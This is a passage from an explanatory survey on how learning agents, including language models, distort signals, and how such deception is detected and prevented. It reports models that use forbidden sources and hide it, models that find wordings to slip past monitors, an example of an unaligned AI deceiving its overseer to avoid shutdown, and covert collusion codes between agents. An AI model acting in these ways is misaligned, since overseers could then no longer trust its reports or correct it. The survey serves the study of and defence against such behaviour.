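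The other two tasks reward harvesting rather than holding a level, and the models also had trouble with these. In one, food grows back faster when the model leaves more of it. GPT-4o mini ended one run by cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4, although the regrowth formula would have let it take 5 at every step without reducing the full supply. In the other task, the model divides 10 units per step between two totals, with diminishing returns on each and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into one total from step 11 until the end. Its last harvest earned about 0.9 points, while the imbalance penalty was 460. A hint in the prompt about balancing the totals made such failures less common but didn't eliminate them.

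It is hard to tell how common the failures were, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs to illustrate failures and give no overall rates. They note that the models succeeded throughout some runs. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in their summary, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that models which started to run away usually didn't recover.

The reward may also have contributed to the overeating. The model earns points for eating whether or not it needs the food, so the reward isn't a pure deviation penalty, and the model is prompted to "optimise for the best rewards". Overeating loses far more than it earns, so the reward doesn't justify it, but the points for eating could still have led to it. Running the two-level task without those points would show whether they did.

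The language models in *BioBlue* could not alter their own readings and had no other agent to mislead, so the experiments can't show whether they would distort a signal. The results do weaken one expectation from the earlier models, that a sender will limit its exaggeration to avoid overshooting its target. If GPT-4o mini had been getting its food from a partner, it might have kept asking for more long after it had too much.

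### Cheaper ways back to a target

Would a language model that reliably held its targets be honest? A small invented example shows where Pihlakas's argument works and where it doesn't.

An agent is 3 units short of food, and its penalty is the square of its shortfall. It can gather food, losing 2 points per unit, or overstate its hunger to a partner who hands food over, with a distortion penalty of 0.5 points per unit received. At a shortfall of $s$, a little more food is worth $2s$ points per unit. If the agent could only gather, it would stop at a shortfall of 1, where this value equals the 2 points lost by gathering, and its total loss would be 5. If it can also mislead its partner, it gets all its food that way, receiving 2.75 units and reducing its shortfall to 0.25 and its total loss to about 1.4.

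An agent that has no target and earns 3 points per unit of food gains 2.5 points from every unit it gets by misleading its partner, so it never has a reason to stop. A target does limit how much the agent that has one takes, as Pihlakas argues, but it doesn't make that agent prefer the honest method.

A target can even remove the distortion entirely if honesty loses the agent fewer points than lying. If the points lost to distortion rise to 2.5 per unit, the agent with a target gathers 2 units and then stops, because a further unit no longer justifies lying. The agent without a target also gathers food, but it can still gain half a point from every unit it obtains by lying. So a bounded goal helps most when the agent can return to its target honestly without losing many points.

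The limit also applies only to one shortfall at a time. An agent that uses a unit of food at every step needs another each time, so over 100 steps it may obtain about 100 units by misleading its partner. Even an agent at its target may have a reason to distort its signals. If it expects a neighbour to take food it will need later, it could falsely report a predator near the supply to keep the neighbour away.

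Having several goals doesn't necessarily prevent false messages either. An agent that also needs water has a reason to limit the time it spends gathering food, but little reason not to send a false message, which takes almost no time and uses no water. To discourage the message, one of the goals would have to depend on accuracy or on the partner's welfare.

Pihlakas expects agents to be unable to exploit loopholes in the grid environments, because the score covers several goals and gives no credit for excess. This is plausible as long as the score depends on the agent's true levels. If it depended on a gauge that the agent could tamper with, the agent could raise its score by changing the reading instead of the level. Having a target would make this easier, because the agent would know which reading to produce.

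### Training on what a rater can see

In all these tests the rewards were just text in a prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained language models on their rewards in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. The receiver is an evaluator rather than another agent pursuing its own goal, and it bases the reward on only part of what the model did, mainly the final result. This is a case of the reading route, because the reward depends directly on what the model lets the evaluator see.

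This kind of training favours deception when hiding something from the evaluator is easier than doing the task well. If the evaluator scores the best honest policy correctly, a worse policy can win in training only if the evaluator overrates it by at least the difference in their true values. For example, the evaluator would have to overrate a policy with a true value of 0.5 by at least 0.3 for it to beat an honest policy with a true value of 0.8.

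Li and colleagues used three tasks:

- *Role-play*: the model plays a professional who has a hidden bad motive or has made a mistake that only it knows about, and a user asks about it.
- *Search*: the model answers factual questions and has access to a forbidden source that contains the answers.
- *Shopping*: the model buys products that match instructions, and has two forbidden tools that make this easier.

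The table gives results for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, in that order. These are small models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The last column shows the results of Li and colleagues' own method.

| | Before training | Trained for task success | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play: deceptive answers (%) | 88.3, 80.9, 69.0 | 93.4, 76.7, 30.9 | 6.3, 9.4, 7.2 |
| Search: uses the forbidden source (%) | 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 99.7, 99.9, 100.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
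| Search: uses it and hides the fact (%) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | 14.6, 7.4, 5.2 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Search: succeeds without it (%) | 15.8, 27.6, 33.2 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 38.2, 46.8, 47.4 |
| Shopping: forbidden tool uses per episode | 5.17, 1.52, 1.38 | 1.02, 1.05, 1.16 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Shopping: succeeds without them (%) | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 1.6, 0.0 | 67.2, 79.7, 85.9 |

The search task gives the clearest evidence that training matters. Models almost never used the forbidden source before training and almost always used it afterwards. Breaking this rule doesn't necessarily distort a signal, because a model that admits using the source gives the evaluator an accurate picture. The measure closest to distortion is how often models used the source and presented the result as ordinary search, which rose from almost nothing to between 5 and 15%.

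Li and colleagues write that training for task success drove deception to nearly 100% in all three tasks. But in role-play, their figures show deception falling in both Qwen models, from 69.0% to 30.9% in the larger one. That model's task score rose sharply at the same time, so it evidently learned to get higher scores from the evaluator without deceiving more. In shopping, forbidden tool use fell to about one use per episode. The models could still have used a tool in nearly every episode, which would fit their almost complete lack of success without one.

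Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the answers used to calculate the role-play rates. It agreed with human reviewers on 93.3% of 480 samples, so judging errors probably don't explain the larger differences. But in the role-play, the model is told to act as someone with something to hide, which may be why the rates were so high before any training.

### Training against a monitor that learns

Li and colleagues' method adds a second language model as a monitor. The monitor reads the full record of what the first model did and writes a claim that names the deceptive behaviour, cites evidence and explains how the evidence connects to the behaviour. A third model, the verifier, checks the claim. If the verifier accepts it, the first model loses reward and the monitor gains reward. The first model and the monitor then train together, with the monitor learning faster.

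In the terms used for the thermometer model, this adds a distortion cost. The first model's payoff is

$$R_{\text{obs}} - \lambda V$$

where $R_{\text{obs}}$ is the reward from the evaluator, $V$ is the verifier's score for the claim of deception and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In training, only positive scores count against the model.

Monitors that don't learn gave much less consistent results. With one fixed monitor, deception in role-play fell at first and then rose sharply, as the model found wordings that the monitor missed. Some models invented respectable reasons for what they had done, and others admitted the mistake but described a deliberate act as an accident. When Li and colleagues used their own monitor without training it, the deception rate in role-play was 22.4% for Qwen3 4B but 96.6% for Qwen3 8B.

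The monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the model it watches. A 3-billion-parameter monitor reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's deception in role-play to 5.6%, and the larger model almost completely stopped using the forbidden source and tools.

Li and colleagues say that when task rewards lie between 0 and 1, any $\lambda$ above 1 cancels whatever the model gains by deceiving. This holds only if the verifier always confirms the deception with a full score. With Qwen3 8B as the verifier, as in the main experiments, the system caught about 91% of deceptive behaviour, but only about 76% with Gemma 3 4B. If deception gains the model a full point, $\lambda$ must then exceed about 1.3 with the Gemma verifier for the average penalty to outweigh the gain.

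They also prove that honest behaviour survives a verifier that makes mistakes, as long as its error stays below a limit. The theorem concerns the verifier's worst error on any input, while the reported error is calculated from the overall share of claims it wrongly rejects or accepts. With Gemma as the verifier, the measured value is 0.485, just under the limit of 0.5. A verifier can stay below the limit on this measure and still fail every time on one kind of lie. A model in training would be most likely to find that kind, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

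### Training beside other learners

In Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues' *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), two language-model agents competed for the same points, whereas an evaluator has no interest of its own in what the model takes. Each agent trained on its own reward in three repeated games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with its actions renamed A and B so that the models wouldn't recognise the game. In another, the agents divided hats, books and balls without speaking.

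The third game, Trust-and-Split, includes a signal that agents can falsify. In each round the agents privately receive different hands from rock, paper and scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each sends one message, then both submit proposals for dividing the coins. At the end of the round they see each other's hands.

Both agents earn more over many rounds if both are honest. Each earns an average of 5 points per coin if the coins always go to whoever values them more, compared with 2.75 if both demand everything and get half each. But in any one round, an agent with the losing hand would gain by claiming to have the winning one. Whoever speaks second can do this easily, because once the first agent has honestly named its hand, the second can name the one that beats it.

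Language models start out fairly cooperative, but several open models lost this tendency in training, even though nobody rewarded them for harming their partners. Their average rewards fell to the level of greedy play in all three games. The trained agents could also exploit leading closed models that had not trained on the games.

An agent can state its hand truthfully and still demand all the coins, so greedy play doesn't prove that the agents lied. Measuring distortion would require comparing agents' claimed hands with their actual hands at several points during training, and checking whether the partner's proposals depend on the claims.

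In this training, the same weights also control both agents, so any tendency to lie would appear in the sender and the receiver together. The receiver could learn to discount claims as the sender learned to inflate them. Messages might then become useless without the sender deceiving the receiver for long.

Piche and colleagues avoided the greedy outcome with a different learning rule, Advantage Alignment. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if it helps the agent more than expected. Advantage Alignment also accounts for how much the action helps the partner, favouring such help after rounds that went well for the agent and discouraging it after rounds that went badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating with partners that cooperated and retaliating against those that didn't. In the two dividing games, they cooperated with cooperative partners and resisted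 greedy ones. Showing the hands after each round probably helps, because an agent can retaliate against a false claim only if it finds out the claim was false.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to train a language model on a deviation penalty alongside other agents whose signals it can alter. *BioBlue* gives models target states but does not train them or include a second agent. Li and colleagues train models whose behaviour can mislead an evaluator, but they reward task success. Piche and colleagues train models alongside each other, but an agent in Trust-and-Split always gains from another coin.

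A modified version of Trust-and-Split could fill the gap. Suppose two agents each privately learn how many coins they need, then state a number. Each agent's penalty is the squared difference between its need and what it receives. A third agent divides 10 coins between them and trains to bring both as close as possible to their needs. At first, it might divide the coins in proportion to the stated numbers.

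If the true needs are 7 and 5 and both agents state them honestly, the first agent gets only 5.8 coins. It could get exactly 7 by claiming about 11.7, and any larger claim would give it too many. If the needs are 4 and 5, it gets 4.4 coins when both are honest, and it would do best to understate its need and claim about 3.3. An agent that earned a point per coin would exaggerate as much as it could in both cases.

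The direction of the distortion would therefore help show whether a trained model was pursuing its target. A model that exaggerated even when there were more than enough coins would be behaving like the runaway models in *BioBlue*. A second group of models could be told about the same penalty in the prompt but not trained on it, which would separate the effects of training and prompting. The agent dividing the coins would need to learn in some runs and stay fixed in others, because a sender's best claim changes once that agent starts to correct for distortion.

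## How signal distortion is detected

In the coin-dividing game proposed above, the experimenter sets each agent's true need, so they could measure distortion as the difference between that need and the number the agent states. Few settings give a tester this much access. A tester may control the messages without knowing the truth, or may have only a log of what happened, and the conclusions they can draw depend on which of these they have.

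### Comparing the signal with the true state

A tester who knows the true state can subtract it from the signal in many situations and average the differences. This removes random noise but leaves any steady gap, which a loose wire could cause as easily as a learned policy. *AI Deception* similarly distinguishes deception in language models from hallucination, in which the sender gains nothing from the receiver's response.

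The changed-target test distinguishes manipulation from a sensor fault. The tester gives the suspected sender a new target, lets it train further, and measures the distortion again. In the thermometer model with $c = 1$ and a B that trusts the reading, moving A's target from 22 to 24 raises the distortion from 1 degree to 2. If a fault makes the sensor read one degree low, the error stays the same when the target changes.

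The table shows how many degrees too low the thermometer reads, calculated from the model. A negative number means it reads too high, assuming A can raise the reading as easily as lower it.

| Source of the gap | Target 18 | Target 20 | Target 22 | Target 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared penalty, B trusts the reading | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Squared penalty, B has learned to correct | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
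| Absolute-distance penalty, B trusts the reading | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Zero within 2 degrees, squared beyond, B trusts the reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A tester who tried only the targets 22 and 24 would mistake the absolute-distance agent for a faulty sensor. Moving the target to the other side of B's own target reveals the distortion, because the gap changes sign. With the tolerance band, A is honest at the first three targets and distorts the signal only at the fourth, so testing a few targets is better than testing two.

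B also needs time to adjust. If A's target moves to 20 but B keeps adding 2 degrees, A still lowers the reading by 1 degree, which is the same gap the faulty sensor produces.

The test shows that the gap depends on the sender's reward, but it can't distinguish the reading route from the receiver route. To tell them apart, the tester can hide the signal from the receiver during further training, as described earlier.

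The closest published work is about language models. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) starts with a program that flips two coins, one to decide whether it trades on insider information and one to decide whether it admits doing so. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks like deceit, but the denial is random and not selected for its effect.

Shkolnikov compares denying a trade that happened, which protects the gains from it, with confessing to a trade that never happened, which brings no such advantage. If a model favours only the profitable falsehood, that is evidence that the advantage matters, but a model that favours both may simply be inaccurate. He also recommends comparing the scores the model assigns to the true and false answers before it picks its words, because language models usually choose words partly at random and can produce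 a lie that they scored as unlikely.

In experiments with two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found that behaviour that looks deceptive can arise without a deceptive mechanism. Other experiments showed that changing what the recipient knows can change how strongly a model favours a false answer. Even when this happens, the model's strategy may have come from the training data or the prompt.

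*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when researchers change a language model's target in its prompt, it is hard to tell whether they have changed what the model believes, led it to play a role, or given it a reason to mislead.

### Changing what the receiver gets

A tester who controls the channel can measure distortion without retraining either agent. Suppose the tester keeps A away from the thermometer for one round, before B can adapt. If B trusts the reading, the room falls from 21 degrees to 20. If A and B have reached the signal-jamming equilibrium, B still adds its usual 2 degrees to the reading, and the room falls from 20 degrees to 18. In both cases, the fall equals the distortion the tester removed.

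Looking only at the outcome would miss the second case, because the room is already exactly at B's target.

The tester can replace a message with one of several substitutes. The first four in the table come from *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), whose agents exchange lists of numbers, and the rest come from *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), whose agents exchange text.

| What the receiver gets | What the comparison tests |
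|---|---|
| The sender's message from a different case | Whether the content of this message matters |
| Random numbers with a similar average and spread | Whether any input of that size has the same effect |
| Zeros | Whether the presence of a message matters |
| The receiver's own message | Whether the receiver needs the sender's information |
| Neutral text with the same number of words | Whether length alone matters |
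| The same message under a different sender's label | Whether the receiver responds to who sent it |
| The same message, after the receiver has committed to an action | Whether something other than the message causes the difference |

*SwarmSafe-Delta* applies its conditions to 959 recorded points where a coordinating agent had already done its work. Only the agent that receives the message runs again, so differences in the coordinator's behaviour cannot explain the result. Sanyal used the same idea in lesions that fed a coupled agent a false value for its partner's energy.

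*Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) reruns a message with the task and the earlier conversation fixed, and measures how the receiver's scores for each possible answer change. It then replaces selected activations inside the receiver to see whether they reproduce the effect. It also checks whether the message corrected the receiver's answer or reinforced an error the agents shared, which a measure of influence alone would not show.

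Silencing a channel is the simplest intervention, but its results are the easiest to misread. A neural network that has never received an empty message may fail when it gets one, even if its usual messages contained nothing useful. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, therefore warn against treating a loss of reward after silencing as proof that the agents were communicating. Substituting messages that the sender could plausibly have sent avoids this problem.

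### A message can carry information and change nothing

Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which messages change the behaviour of the agent that receives them. Their experiments show that agents can learn to signal even when no other agent listens.

Two agents saw a table of payoffs for each of them, exchanged messages, and then acted at the same time. The payoffs changed at random every round. Lowe and colleagues measured signalling by speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

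$$SC = \sum_{a,m} p(a,m)\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

The measure is zero if the message carries no information about the action. When each agent had two actions, it reached 0.202, and in the example shown, one agent appeared to announce its moves clearly.

They then trained agents while replacing every message with a random one before the other agent saw it, so the messages agents sent could not affect either agent's reward. Speaker consistency was still 0.198.

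The network's design caused this, because the same internal layers fed both the action and the message, so whatever distinguished the actions also distinguished the messages. Consistency stayed at 0.171 when the message output received no training, and fell to 0.028 when actions and messages had separate networks.

Lowe and colleagues introduced the causal influence of communication to measure listening. The tester holds the situation fixed, gives the receiver each possible message in turn, and records how the probabilities of its actions change. The lowest possible value in their results for two-action games is 1.386, although the usual formula for mutual information would give zero. The average was 1.408, and 89.3% of the games were within 2% of the minimum, which indicates very little influence. The receivers had little use for the messages because they could predict the other agent's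 next move about as well from the payoff tables.

The measure has to be calculated with the situation held fixed. Suppose a sender always announces its action truthfully and the receiver always picks the best reply. If the payoffs vary at random between rounds, each reply is equally common after each announcement, so pooling the rounds completely hides the connection between announcement and reply. The published measure also covers only the next action. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) describes a version for longer interactions that compares how uncertain the receiver's actions are with and without the messages.

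A tester looking for manipulation therefore needs to measure both whether a message is false and whether it influences the receiver. Blumenkamp and Prorok's message visualisations could show that the content was false, but not that it affected the receiver. A large influence alone does not show manipulation either, since a perfectly honest sender would be expected to have one too.

### A causal definition of deception

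Whether influence counts as deception depends partly on what the receiver would have done if it had known the truth. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines deception using this counterfactual. The definition requires a causal model of the whole game, showing what each agent observes and what affects each reward.

Let agent S be the sender, agent R the receiver and $V$ the variable in question. The policies of S and R, $\pi_S$ and $\pi_R$, form a Nash equilibrium, and R makes decision $D_R$. Let $D_R^V$ be R's decision in a modified game in which R also observes $V$ before deciding. The definition has three steps.

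1. *Influence incentive.* S has some policy $\pi'_S$ that is not a best response to $\pi_R$ and would lead R to act differently, even once R had responded to it as well as possible:
$$D_R(\pi_S,\pi_R)\neq D_R(\pi'_S,\pi'_R)\quad\text{for every best response }\pi'_R\text{ to }\pi'_S$$
2. *Signalling incentive.* S has an influence incentive in the original game but not at any equilibrium of the modified game. Its influence therefore works only through what R can infer about $V$.
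3. *Deception incentive.* S has a signalling incentive, and R would act differently if it observed $V$:
$$D_R(\pi_S,\pi_R)\neq D_R^V(\pi_S,\pi''_R)\quad\text{for every best response }\pi''_R\text{ to }\pi_S\text{ in the modified game}$$

The symbol $\neq$ means that the two decisions differ with some probability above zero.

In Ward and colleagues' main example, S is an AI system that is either aligned with a human overseer's preferences ($V = 1$) or not ($V = -1$), with equal probability. S knows which, but the overseer R does not. S either helps people ($D_S = 1$) or doesn't ($D_S = -1$). R sees this, and then either leaves S running ($D_R = 1$) or shuts it down ($D_R = -1$). The arrows of the graph are

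$$V \to D_S \to D_R,\qquad V, D_S, D_R \to U_S,\qquad V, D_R \to U_R$$

An arrow into a decision marks something the agent observes, and the other arrows mark effects on the rewards, which are

$$U_S = V D_S + 10 D_R,\qquad U_R = V D_R$$

In the equilibrium under study, S always helps, and R would shut S down only if S didn't help, so R never shuts S down. An unaligned S loses 1 point by helping but gains 10 by staying on, for a total of 9. If it refused to help, R would shut it down and its total would be −9.

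All three steps hold:

- If S helped only when aligned, R would shut it down half the time, so S has an influence incentive.
- With an added arrow from $V$ to $D_R$, R would shut down every unaligned system whatever S did. S would have no influence left, so it has a signalling incentive in the original game.
- With that arrow R shuts S down half the time, and without it R never does, so S has an incentive to deceive R about its type.

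Ward and colleagues also prove that no agent has an incentive to signal a variable that the receiver already observes at every decision, and therefore none to deceive the receiver about it. If R already observes $V$, adding the arrow changes nothing, so the original and modified games are the same, and S cannot have an influence incentive in one but lack it in the other. For the thermometer, this means that a second sensor protects B completely if it is accurate, B can always read it, and A can't tamper with it. If A can tamper with it, the sensor only gives B another reading that A may have distorted.

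They also prove a theorem that the receiver does best when the sender is truthful, provided the sender affects the receiver's reward only through the receiver's own decision. This theorem does not cover the leader in the quadratic incentive game, because the follower's effort also directly affects the leader's cost. That is consistent with the small benefit the leader could get from distortion.

### Where the definition is too broad or too narrow

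Influence can pass the second step but fail the third. Suppose S decides whether to show a human commander an intelligence report on whether a nuclear attack is incoming. S wants to prevent a launch whatever the consequences and cannot read the report. If an attack is more likely than not, the commander would launch without further information, so S reveals the report, hoping it will show that no attack is coming. S influences the commander's decision only by informing them, and has no incentive to deceive. If an attack is unlikely, S withholds the report. Under the definition, S then has an incentive to deceive, even though it doesn't know what the report contains.

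The definition also covers side effects. In a third example, S earns its reward by giving the exact location of a diamond in coordinates that the human can't understand. The human has to guess whether the diamond is still in the vault. S gains nothing from a wrong guess, but under the definition it has an incentive to deceive because it could have informed the human and didn't. This isn't manipulation by the standard used so far, because S's reward doesn't depend on the human's response.

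In the thermometer model, the definition misses distortion that B has learned to correct. Here $V$ is the temperature before B turns on the heater. At the signal-jamming equilibrium, B heats as much as it would if it could see $V$, so the third step fails. In Ward and colleagues' terms, A's policy is truthful even though the thermometer is 2 degrees wrong. If B doesn't know whether A's target is 20 or 24, the room ends up at 19 or 21 instead of 20. B would then act differently if it saw the temperature, and A has an incentive to deceive. The definition doesn't cover a naive B, because trusting a distorted reading isn't a best response.

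*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* uses a later version of the definition that adds belief and intention, and infers both from behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently on observing that it was false. It intends an outcome, roughly, if it would no longer mind switching to another policy once that outcome was guaranteed. S then deceives R about a statement if three conditions hold:

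- S intentionally causes R's decision.
- R believes the statement, and it is false.
- S does not believe the statement.

The paper's example is a war game in which S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S gets 1 point for taking its preferred action, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak, and 2 points for avoiding an attack. R prefers to attack only a weak S. At equilibrium, S always defends, and R attacks only if S retreats.

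When S is weak, R acts as though it had seen that S was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak, so R falsely believes that S is strong. A weak S would retreat if R were certain not to attack, so S intends to prevent the attack. S does not itself believe that it is strong. It defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its own strength. This may be why the third condition does not require S to believe that it is weak.

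Under this version, the diamond example would no longer count as deception, because S would give the same coordinates whatever the human was going to guess. The researchers' program checks the conditions in every possible setting of a game, so in these small games it finds every case of deception and raises no false alarms. They note that larger games may have too many settings to check. Their experiments also keep the receiver's policy fixed.

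Testers rarely have a complete causal model of trained agents, but they could approximate the modified game by giving the receiver the true state and training it further. If the receiver's behaviour changes and the sender's influence disappears, that influence probably depended on the receiver not knowing the true state.

### Working from logs

A tester with only a log has to look for facts that the sender could not alter. If the thermometer always reads 20, its readings don't reveal any distortion, but the heater's power use might. When it is 0 outside, keeping the room at 21 takes about 5% more power than keeping it at 20, because heat loss is roughly proportional to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. In the Slurm experiment, the scheduler's own records could similarly contradict a forged message.

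Replaying a log can confirm that it matches what the agents did, but Liu (2026) notes in *Auditability Is Not One Property* that replay can't establish that whoever recorded the log was honest. Rules inferred from logs can also predict behavior in new situations poorly. The rules Liu extracted from separately trained agents had an overlap of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the agents chose the same action in new states only 51.4% of the time, no better than chance.

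A tester can detect more if the log contains the full prompts and the same model can be run again. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, used both to find secret codes in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers. In some of them, the first letter of one seller's messages showed a partner whether to keep the price (S) or lower it (L).

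The test rewords a logged message without changing its meaning, and then replays the prompt to a fresh copy of the model. It does this once with the partner's private instructions and once without them, to represent an outsider. For each listener, the response to the wording is the average of

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|p(a\mid\text{original}) - p(a\mid\text{reworded})\right|$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability of action $a$. Denamganaï subtracts the difference that random variation alone would produce, and then subtracts the outsider's score from the partner's. A code should affect only the partner.

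The result was 0.59 with the code alone, and 0.48 or 0.53 when the seller also stated an intention in plain words. In the three conditions without a code, including open collusion, it was between −0.10 and −0.01. A language model that read only the suspected seller's messages found nothing in any of the 50 markets. A language model that read every seller's messages flagged 9 of the 10 markets with no collusion.

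This test detects hidden channels but misses false statements. If a robot reports a 10% battery charge when it has 40%, any faithful rewording repeats the false figure, and the robot's partner and an outsider react to it the same way. Denamganaï assumes that the colluding agents don't know about the test.

### Reading a model's activations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for deception with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a property from the activations inside a network. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments for answers to factual questions. Accuracy was no better than chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70 to 80% for models above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions trained to reason.

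A probe can have a high average score and still miss many deceptive runs when its threshold allows few false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning it had a 97.9% chance of ranking a random deceptive example above a random honest one. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs with a threshold that raised a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when that rate was 1%.

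The activations in that test came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed records of runs by Gemini, a different model. The probe therefore measured GLM-4.7-Flash's internal response to the records, which is useful to an auditor but gives no information about Gemini's internal state.

A probe may also detect something related to deception rather than deception itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on models playing characters who hold false views, and notes that many probes presented as deception detectors were in effect trained to detect lies. A model can mislead with a true statement, and an actor can say false things without misleading anyone. *Telling FIBS* (2026) studies a harder case, in which researchers can't tell from the transcript alone whether the model is deceiving anyone and have to know how it was trained. It reports that its probes can detect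 some deception of this kind.

Probes detect distortion through a difference between what the sender represents and what it signals, but a simple sender may have no such difference. For example, a thermometer agent that has learned to lower every reading by one degree never needs to represent the true temperature. A probe could therefore miss the distortion, while the changed-target test would still show it changing with A's target.

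## How signal distortion is prevented

A distorts the thermometer because it can change the reading, because B heats the room in response, and because A gains more from the warmer room than it loses by distorting the reading. A designer can try to remove any of these conditions. Two remedies described earlier are a penalty that is zero near the target and a monitor that shows an evaluator more of what a model did. Others change the sensors, the sender's reward or the sender's assumptions, or rely on other agents to report misconduct.

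### A second thermometer

Suppose B averages A's thermometer with a second one that A can't reach. Lowering one thermometer by $d$ lowers the average by $d/2$, so B overheats the room by only $d/2$. A's loss becomes

$$\left(2-\frac{d}{2}\right)^2 + c\,d^2$$

With $c = 1$, A's best distortion falls from 1 degree to 0.8, and the room warms by 0.4 degrees instead of 1.

The distortion doesn't always fall. With $c = 0.1$, it rises from 1.8 to 2.9 degrees, because A now needs twice as much distortion for the same warmth and the extra distortion is still worthwhile for A. But the room warms by only 1.4 degrees, down from 1.8.

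If B knew that the second thermometer was exact, it would ignore the first. Averaging makes sense only when both thermometers have random errors, since averaging two independent errors halves their variance. With $c = 1$ and a B that doesn't correct for distortion, averaging is more accurate than using the clean thermometer alone only if the random error of each has a standard deviation above about 0.57 degrees.

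Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, argue more generally for relying less on a signal that others can alter. In their model, data become less informative the more decisions depend on them, so a decision-maker should commit to underusing them. Without this commitment, B would have an incentive to give the reading more weight once A had settled for a small distortion, and if A expected this, it would distort more.

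A second thermometer also helps when B corrects for distortion but doesn't know A's target. In the earlier example, where the target was equally likely to be 20 or 24, the room ended up at 19 or 21. If B commits to averaging and makes the best correction, the room ends up at 19.6 or 20.4.

### When the sender can alter every sensor

If A can lower both thermometer readings and incurs a penalty of $c\,d^2$ for lowering each by $d$, its best distortion is $2/(1+2c)$ on both. With $c = 1$, the room warms by two-thirds of a degree. But if a single action lowers both readings, such as cooling the wall the thermometers hang on, the second thermometer gives no protection. It may do harm, because B could take the agreement between them as a sign that both are right.

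Two thermometers can still help if the action affects them by different amounts. Suppose the cold wall lowers the first reading by 1 degree and the second by half a degree. In a room at 20 degrees, they show 19 and 19.5. If B knows the two-to-one ratio, it can double the second reading and subtract the first, which gives 20 however much A cools the wall. But this magnifies random errors, giving the result ten times the variance of a simple average.

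Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, prove that this difference in response is essential. They consider a landowner who earns money for carbon stored in soil and can inflate the measurement by drying the ground first. Sensor model $i$ reports

$$Y_i = \theta + \alpha_i s + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\theta$ is the true carbon level, $s$ the amount of manipulation, $\alpha_i$ the model's sensitivity to it and $\varepsilon_i$ random noise. If every sensitivity equals $\alpha$, drying the ground produces exactly the same pattern of reports as honest soil with a carbon level of $\theta + \alpha s$. A payment rule that uses only the reports must treat the two cases alike. So if the rule never pays an honest landowner less for having more carbon, drying can't be worse than honesty. If the sensitivities differ, a standard regression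 can estimate $\theta$ and $s$ separately, and a penalty on the estimate of $s$ makes honesty the best choice.

Song and colleagues used eight machine-learning models as the sensors and measured their sensitivities by adding simulated moisture to 37,280 European soil spectra. The sensitivities ranged from 0.004 to 1. They then used the formula above to simulate reports. Under the strongest manipulation, seven simpler ways of combining the reports overstated carbon by 31 to 57% on average, while the regression understated it by 1.3%. Without manipulation, however, the regression's average error was 57%, compared with 24% for a mean that gives more weight to more precise models.

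The method also needs the right sensitivities. The researchers calibrated the sensitivities for moisture alone, and a landowner might find another treatment that affects all the models almost equally. Protecting against $k$ kinds of manipulation requires at least $k+1$ sensors with suitably different responses. A landowner who controls everyone who submits a report can also raise the payment by adding the same amount to each report, which leaves the differences between reports unchanged.

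### Fines for false reports

Shao, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement*, penalize distortion. Their agents trade electricity on behalf of households with solar panels and batteries. The market uses Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which make honest bidding the best strategy as long as the market finds the allocation with the highest total value. Small devices may not have time to find this allocation. If the market guarantees only a fraction $\alpha$ of the highest value, an agent may gain by misreporting what electricity is worth to it.

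Shao and colleagues put this gain at no more than $(1-\alpha)C$, where $C$ limits how much any one agent can change the total value. The operator catches a false bid with probability $\rho$ and immediately charges a fine $\Pi$. Lying is unprofitable if

$$\Pi > \frac{(1-\alpha)\,C}{\rho}$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, $C = 100$ and $\rho = 0.2$, an agent gains at most 10 by lying. A liar pays the fine one time in five, so a fine of 50 costs 10 on average. The fine must therefore exceed 50 to make lying unprofitable.

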